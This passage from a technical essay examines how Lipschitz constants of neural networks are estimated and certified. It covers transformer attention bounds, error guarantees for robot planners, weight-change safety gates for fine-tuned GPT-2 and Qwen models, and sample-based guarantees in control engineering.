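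One test used a random network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU units, which have a slope of 0.01 below zero. The gradient norm at the centre was 0.0015, while the layer product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The bound from the tightest version of the method dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and the bound from a faster version did so at 1/125. At still smaller radii, both bounds came close to the gradient norm, so the lower and upper bounds nearly met. In larger balls, the certified bounds were many orders of magnitude above the gradient norm.

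The gain on a trained network was smaller but still useful. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian, the layer product was 236. Over a small sample of images, the local bounds gave certified distances 6.14 times as long on average as the layer product did. On some random networks, the method beat a split version of LipSDP by factors of more than 10⁷ and 10⁹. Those factors are partly due to a difference in region, because LipSDP's bounds are global and the random networks were nearly flat inside the ball covered by the local bounds.

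For a tanh unit whose input lies between a and b, the paper gives the steepest slope as 1 − tanh²(min(|a|, |b|)). This formula is wrong when a is negative and b is positive. For the interval from −1 to 1, it gives 0.42, but the slope at 0 is 1. The paper's general definition is correct, and the mistake may not affect the software. But this mistake and the faulty variant of LipSDP are reasons to check a certified bound against sampled gradients, since any one of them could refute it.

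Other recent methods try to verify that a bound is exact or to make it exact. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) computes an upper bound by semidefinite programming, with constraints specific to ReLU units, and adds a test that can verify that the bound equals the true local constant. Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026), in *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, divide the input region into boxes, bound the network's derivatives above and below on each box, and keep splitting the boxes that contribute most to the uncertainty. They aim to certify integrals of the derivatives, which measure overall steepness rather than the maximum. Their experiments use only networks with one or two inputs.

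### Transformers

For transformers, the architecture behind large language models, even a loose global bound is usually out of reach. Luo and colleagues explain that standard self-attention, the operation by which each token takes in information from the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Suppose each token is a single number, all the weights are 1, and the three tokens are −R, 0 and R. If the middle token changes slightly, its output changes by

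(1 + 2R²)/3

times as much. This is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so the ratio has no upper limit. The cause is that attention multiplies one token by another to decide how much weight each gets.

Over a bounded region, attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, and Luo and colleagues list several upper bounds on it published in 2024 and 2025. For a region of fixed size and a sequence of n tokens, a bound by Hu and colleagues grows with n², while one by Castin and colleagues grows with √n. Some growth is unavoidable because, if every token attends only to the first one, moving that token moves all n outputs equally, and the total Euclidean change is √n times the change in a single output.

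Multiplying such bounds over many layers brings back the layer-product problem. With 1,000 tokens and a value matrix of norm 1, the bound by Castin and colleagues is at least 55 for one attention layer, so twelve layers give more than 10²⁰, not counting the rest of the network. A 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues uses the actual attention weights and can be much smaller where a token attends almost entirely to one other token. Certifying a region with it requires finding the attention weights in that region that make the bound largest.

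Khromov and Singh report only lower bounds for their vision transformer, computed from the Jacobian norms at 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Without a finite upper bound over all inputs, the factor C/S is infinite, and the measurements don't limit how far the true constant could exceed the sampled values.

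## From an estimated constant to a guarantee about new inputs

A Lipschitz constant lets us use a model's behaviour at a tested input to bound its behaviour at a new one. Most uses of an estimated constant rely on this bound, which follows from the triangle inequality.

### The error at the nearest known input

Let f be the model, g the true function and e(x) = f(x) − g(x) the model's error. Suppose that e has Lipschitz constant L over some region, and that someone has measured the error at a known input z there. For a new input x in the region, e(x) is e(z) plus the difference e(x) − e(z), so

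‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(z)‖ + L ‖x − z‖.

This holds for every known input, so we can use whichever gives the lowest limit, usually the nearest. To get a single limit for the whole region, let E be the largest error at any known input and b the largest distance from any point in the region to its nearest known input. The error at any point in the region is then at most E + Lb.

Suppose the true function in the running example is g(x) = x. The error is then 9 max(0, x − 0.9), whose Lipschitz constant is 9. If the known inputs are 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9, the error is zero at all of them and b is 0.1, so the limit is 0.9, which equals the error at x = 1. But someone who estimated L from those ten inputs would get zero and conclude that the model has no error anywhere.

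The constant L in this inequality is the Lipschitz constant of the error function. It can lie anywhere between the difference and the sum of the model's constant and the true function's constant, here between 9 and 11. A certified bound on the model alone is therefore not enough, and estimating L requires the true outputs as well as the model's. The inequality can also be applied to the model's output or margin without labels, but then it limits only how much the output changes, not how wrong it is.

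In high dimensions, the distance term can make the limit on the error useless. If images have 784 independent uniform pixels, the nearest of 10,000 known images is about 10.5 away from a new one. Even with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, the error could then grow by about 1, which is the full range of a probability.

### Planning with learned dynamics

Knuth and colleagues apply the inequality to robots. A network predicts a robot's next state from its current state and the command it receives, and a planner uses these predictions to find a path to a goal. The method works as follows:

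1. Train the network on one set of recorded movements, and collect a second, independent set nearby for estimating the constant.
2. Discard training points with unusually large errors, and define the trusted region as everything within a distance r of a remaining training point.
3. Within this region, compute the steepest slope of the error function in each of many batches of pairs, fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima, and test the fit.
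4. Raise the fitted ceiling to an upper confidence limit. For 97.5 percent confidence, this means adding 1.96 standard errors.
5. Compute the error bound ε = E + Lb. If L is 1 or more, give up. If r is larger than ε, stop. Otherwise set r slightly above ε and return to step 3.

The stopping rule keeps the robot inside the trusted region. The robot may land up to ε away from the predicted state, so the planner uses only points at least ε inside the border. Any point within r − ε of a single training point qualifies, which makes the check fast. Since b is at most r, the rule is sure to hold once

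r > E / (1 − L).

With E = 0.1, this requires a radius above 0.114 if L is 0.12, but above 1 if L is 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no radius satisfies it.

Prediction errors would normally build up from step to step. The planner prevents this by accepting a step only if, from anywhere within ε of the planned state, the robot has a command that the model predicts will take it exactly to the next planned state. The robot then lands within ε of that state, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The method requires at least as many controls as state variables. It also requires Lipschitz constants for two parts of the network, so it estimates three constants in total. If each estimate is high enough with probability 97.5 percent, independently of the others, then all three are high enough with probability 0.975³, or about 93 percent. Without independence, the probability is still at least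 92.5 percent.

Knuth and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems. The table gives the upper confidence limit on L for the error function, and the largest distance between the robot and its plan.

| System | Training points | Held-out points | Limit on L | Error bound ε | Worst distance from plan | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 70 |
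| Quadrotor | 9 million | 1 million | 0.216 | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 100 |
| Robot arm | 2,475 | 275 | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 25 |
| Robot arm with obstacles | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.166 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 20 |

In the two-dimensional test, the fitted ceiling was 0.117. Knuth and colleagues compared against a baseline planner that ignored the trusted region and did not check whether feedback was possible. They gave it the better of two models in each run, one of them trained on all 10,000 points, but the robot still strayed up to 15.2 from its plan. The trusted region was not enough by itself, because the robot strayed by 12.8 on average when it followed the trusted plans without feedback.

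### What the 93 percent covers

The error bound held in every run, including all 70 for the two-dimensional system. Those 70 runs give 95 percent confidence that the bound would fail in at most 4.2 percent of runs whose starts and goals come from the same source as these. This conclusion does not require a Lipschitz constant, but the guarantee is meant to be much stronger, covering every plan the method accepts. The runs are only a weak test of the estimate of L, because the bound also includes the largest training error, which does not depend on L.

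Knuth and colleagues state that the confidence is valid only in the limit of infinitely many pairs per batch. Their samples were far from this limit. The 1,000 held-out points form only 500 separate pairs, enough for 50 batches of ten. Larger batches have to reuse points, so their maxima are no longer independent. For the first robot arm, 275 points had to represent a 14-dimensional space, with seven dimensions for the joints and seven for the commands.

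The fit for the two-dimensional system passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a p-value of 0.56, but distributions with a much higher upper limit could also pass.

The confidence limit also assumes that the maxima follow a reverse Weibull distribution. A standard error measures how much the fitted ceiling would vary between samples if that were true. If it isn't, the true constant can be far outside the interval. The limit was only 0.6 percent above the fitted ceiling, while CLEVER missed the exact constants of small networks by 37 and 28 percent. The 93 percent is therefore better read as a description of the fit than as the probability that the robot is safe.

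### Changing the weights of GPT-2

The same reasoning can be applied to a model's weights. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks when a system that keeps modifying itself can accept a change without repeating a full safety test. The proposed rule accepts any change to the weights that is smaller than

r = m / L,

where m is the margin by which the current weights pass the test, and L limits how fast the tested quantity can change as the weights change. This is the formula for a classifier's safe radius, with weights in place of inputs. It gives no information about the model's sensitivity to its inputs.

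The demonstration uses GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Scrivens fine-tuned it by training 147,456 weights in small added matrices. The fine-tuned model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 16.3 on held-out text. Scrivens counted a model as safe if its perplexity stayed below twice this value, which leaves a margin of 16.3.

To estimate L by finite differences, Scrivens changed the weights in 100 random directions, at sizes from 0.1 to 50 percent of their norm, and measured the change in perplexity. The estimate was 0.168, including a safety factor of five, so the largest measured ratio was about 0.034. The formula gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at half the norm of the weights, or 2.53. All 50 sampled changes within this smaller radius were safe. Of 100 larger changes, eight were unsafe, all of them more than 1.5 times the radius from the original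 weights.

The cap makes the result much safer than the formula alone would. Every change of up to 2.53 is safe as long as the true constant over the ball of that radius is at most 6.4, or 38 times the estimate. The uncapped radius is much more doubtful. An unsafe change at distance d shows that the constant over a ball of radius d is at least 16.3/d. If one of the eight was at twice the capped radius, for example, the constant over that larger ball is at least 3.2, or 19 times the estimate, and the uncapped rule would have accepted an unsafe model.

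Random directions are also a weak test with this many weights. If perplexity were a linear function of the weights, the steepest of 100 random directions would typically give about 1/140 of the true constant, and an estimate five times larger would still be 28 times too low. The radius would then be about 3.4 instead of 97. The 50 safe changes show with 95 percent confidence that at most 6 percent of random changes of this kind are unsafe, but they show little about fine-tuning, which follows a gradient instead of moving in random directions.

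The measurements suggest that the Lipschitz bound is loose, since perplexity rose by at most 0.05 while the bound with L = 0.168 allows a rise of 0.43. Scrivens interprets the smallest margin inside the ball, 16.26, as a sign that the bound is tight.

The paper describes its rate of false acceptances as zero, provided that the estimated constant is a valid upper bound. If L is at least the true constant, every change inside the ball is safe. This theorem holds however L was obtained, so it does not show that the estimate is large enough. Safe samples cannot establish this either, because we would also expect them if the estimate were too low but the steep directions were rare.

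Scrivens replies that the condition is a falsifiable engineering claim that gets stronger with better estimation. But a classifier that sorts changes into safe and unsafe must make some errors wherever the two kinds overlap. This difference is real if someone can prove the constant, but more sampling can only refute the condition.

The paper also gives an analytic bound for transformers, with a radius of 0.00018 per layer for GPT-2. Each listed radius is 0.3 divided by the number of layers and by that layer's own constant. The paper's derivation also includes the factor by which later layers can magnify a change, but the listed radii leave it out, so they are not proved either.

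Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, compares estimated Lipschitz constants with analytic bounds for small robot controllers. With 84 weights, the estimate was 7.64, including a safety factor of 2.5, and the bound was 53.6. With 17,408 weights, the estimate was 8.50 and the bound was 6,533. The true constant could be close to either number, and we cannot tell from the samples which is nearer, because all sampled changes were safe even at the larger radius that the estimate gives.

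### Inputs from another source

A valid Lipschitz constant holds for every input in its region, however often that input occurs, but an estimate depends on the distribution the sample came from. If no kind of pair is more than k times as common among new inputs as it was in the sample, a violation rate of 1 percent can rise to at most k percent. In the running example, 1 percent of uniform pairs have a ratio of 10. If all the new inputs are above 0.9, pairs with both inputs above 0.9 become 100 times as common, and every pair has a ratio of 10.

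The trusted region of Knuth and colleagues is a partial remedy, because it keeps the planner out of places where it has no data. The baseline used similar networks and failed mainly because it planned outside the region. But distance from the data can be used to detect a new source only if inputs from that source are farther from the data than ordinary inputs are, and images from a new source often aren't.

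An adversary is the extreme case of a new source of inputs. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, give each output a safety level, which is negative if the output is unsafe. Against an adversary, the relevant level is the lowest that any possible input can produce. For random inputs, they use the highest level that the output meets or exceeds with a chosen probability.

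Suppose an output of the running example is safe if it is at most 1.4, so the safety level is 1.4 − f(x). For 90 percent of uniform inputs, f(x) is at most 0.9 and the safety level is at least 0.5. The lowest level is −0.5, at x = 1. A random input produces an unsafe output 5 percent of the time, while an adversary who can choose any x can produce one every time.

Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random uncertainty often models reality better than the worst case does. A random model suits sensor noise, but no number of random samples turns a probabilistic guarantee into a worst-case one. Scrivens lists the lack of an adversarial analysis among the limitations of the work on weight changes.

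### Reusing the held-out data

Held-out data lose their value if the tester uses them both to choose the model and to judge it. Suppose a tester tries 20 models, and 1 percent of pairs are steep in each. The tester draws a separate sample of 299 independent pairs for each model and accepts the model if none of them is steep. Each model has a 5 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent.

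If the tester lists the 20 models in advance, a larger sample solves the problem. Allowing each model an error probability of 0.05/20 keeps the total at 5 percent. This takes 597 pairs, and the tester can use the same pairs for all the models. A thousand models would take only 986 pairs, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

The calculation fails if the tester looks at the ratios and adjusts the model to reduce them. The tester is then choosing among an unlimited number of models, and some of them will look smooth only on the sample. The safe remedy is to recompute the ratios on a sample that nobody has looked at.

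The method of Knuth and colleagues has a mild form of this problem. Each time it enlarges the trusted region, it estimates L again from the same held-out set, and it stops as soon as the result is low enough. The stated confidence is for a region chosen in advance, but this stopping rule favours regions where the estimate happens to be too low. The effect is probably small, because each region contains the one before and the estimates should rise and fall together.

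### Retraining after the estimate

An estimate of the Lipschitz constant applies only to the weights it was computed for. A later update can change the constant greatly while barely changing the outputs. For example, adding a tent-shaped bump of height 0.001 whose sides are each 0.00001 wide changes no output by more than 0.001, but it changes the slope by 100 on each side. So even if a retrained model gives nearly the same answers on old test data, the constant estimated before retraining may no longer hold.

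Scrivens handles repeated updates with a procedure called ball chaining. The system accepts changes inside the current ball and, after some steps, moves to a new centre. There it measures the margin and estimates the constant again to get a new ball. In the controller experiments, Scrivens applies a safety factor of 2.5 to each estimate.

The results show that the estimates can fail. In one experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had to avoid obstacles while its controller improved. Four of five runs accepted no unsafe change, but the fifth accepted six in 400 checks. The theorem rules out every such error on the tested scenarios if the margin is correct and the constant is valid, so at least one estimate was probably too low despite the safety factor.

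The chance that at least one estimate is too low also grows with the number of estimates. Scrivens applied ball chaining to 200 fine-tuning steps of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, and moved the ball 42 times. If each new estimate had a 97.5 percent chance of being high enough, independently of the rest, the chance that all 42 were high enough would be only 35 percent.

The safety score in the Qwen experiment is also a problem. The safety test first used ten prompts, and the model passed every time. With 50 prompts, the test rejected 20 of the 49 versions checked, and the final model failed with a score of 0.98. The score appears to be the share of prompts the model handled safely, which would change in jumps of 0.02. Unless such a score is constant, it has no finite Lipschitz constant and can't be used to derive a safe radius. A score that changes continuously with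 the weights would avoid these jumps.

### Guarantees from samples in control engineering

Control engineers also have to draw conclusions about a whole region from a finite number of trials. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) compares two main approaches. The scenario approach gives a probabilistic guarantee without using a Lipschitz constant, while the Lipschitz approach can rule out violations entirely if the constant is known.

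The scenario approach finds the best solution that satisfies a condition at N independent random samples. If the problem is convex and has k unknowns,

N ≥ (2/ε) (ln(1/δ) + k)

samples are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − δ, that a new sample violates the condition with probability at most ε. Finding the smallest L that is at least as large as every sampled ratio is a problem of this kind with one unknown. An exact version of the formula then gives 299 independent pairs for ε = 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the same number as for a 99th percentile.

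Anderson and Sojoudi use this approach to find an ellipse that contains the outputs of a network with five inputs and two outputs. The spread of the sampled outputs sets the ellipse's shape, which leaves three unknowns, two for its centre and one for its size. With ε = 10 percent and δ = 0.00001, the formula requires 291 random inputs. They report an ellipse that contains only safe outputs and, with 99.999 percent confidence, contains the output for at least 90 percent of inputs. Strictly, the formula applies only if the shape is chosen without using these 291 samples, so a separate sample should set it. A much larger network with two outputs would need the same number of samples. Higher confidence requires few extra samples because the number of samples, N, grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, but halving ε doubles N.

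Samari and colleagues point out that the scenario approach cannot rule out rare but critical violations. It also requires independent samples from the distribution of inputs the network will receive in use, so its guarantee does not cover inputs from a new source or an adversary.

The Lipschitz approach uses the nearest-point inequality. Write the safety condition as h(x) ≤ 0, and choose samples so that every point of the region is within a distance b of one of them. If h has Lipschitz constant L and its largest sampled value is M, the condition holds everywhere whenever

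M + Lb ≤ 0.

This result involves no probability, so within the region it also holds for inputs chosen by an adversary. However, it requires a valid L, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension. The table compares the two approaches on a unit cube. The grid uses b = 0.1, and the scenario approach uses a single unknown, ε = 1 percent and 95 percent confidence.

| Dimensions | Grid points | Random samples |
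|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 299 |
| 2 | 64 | 299 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 299 |
| 10 | about 1.1 trillion | 299 |

Using an estimated constant in this formula can produce a false proof. Suppose someone claims that the output of the running example never exceeds 1.7, and samples the output at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. The largest sampled output is 1.4, so M is −0.3, and b is 0.05. The largest ratio among the ten samples is 5.5, which gives −0.3 + 5.5 × 0.05 = −0.025. This seems to prove the claim, but the claim is false because the output at x = 1 is 1.9. With the true constant of 10, the sum is 0.2, so the method correctly gives no proof.

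Random samples can replace the grid. According to Samari and colleagues, the Lipschitz approach still rules out violations, but only with a chosen confidence, because the samples might leave a large gap. Ordinary held-out data are harder to use because they may not be independent or evenly spread. Grids and random samples both suit simulators best, where engineers can start the system from any state.

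Zaker, Angeli and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks*, use the Lipschitz approach to show that a network of 10,000 connected oscillators settles to the same behaviour from any starting state. They treat the equations of motion as unknown and allow for measurement noise up to a known limit. Because they analyse each oscillator separately, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the size of one oscillator rather than the size of the whole network. They describe the guarantee as having "confidence level 1 (when the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is given)", and they propose an algorithm that estimates this constant from data. If the constant is estimated, the guarantee is conditional in the same way as the one for GPT-2.

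Knowing a system's structure can make the constant unnecessary. If a system is linear and free of noise, a single sufficiently varied experiment determines its behaviour completely. Samari and colleagues also discuss monotone systems, which preserve the order of their starting states. Similarly, the output in the running example never decreases as x grows. If we know this, the single measurement f(1) = 1.9 proves that the output never exceeds 1.9 on the interval.
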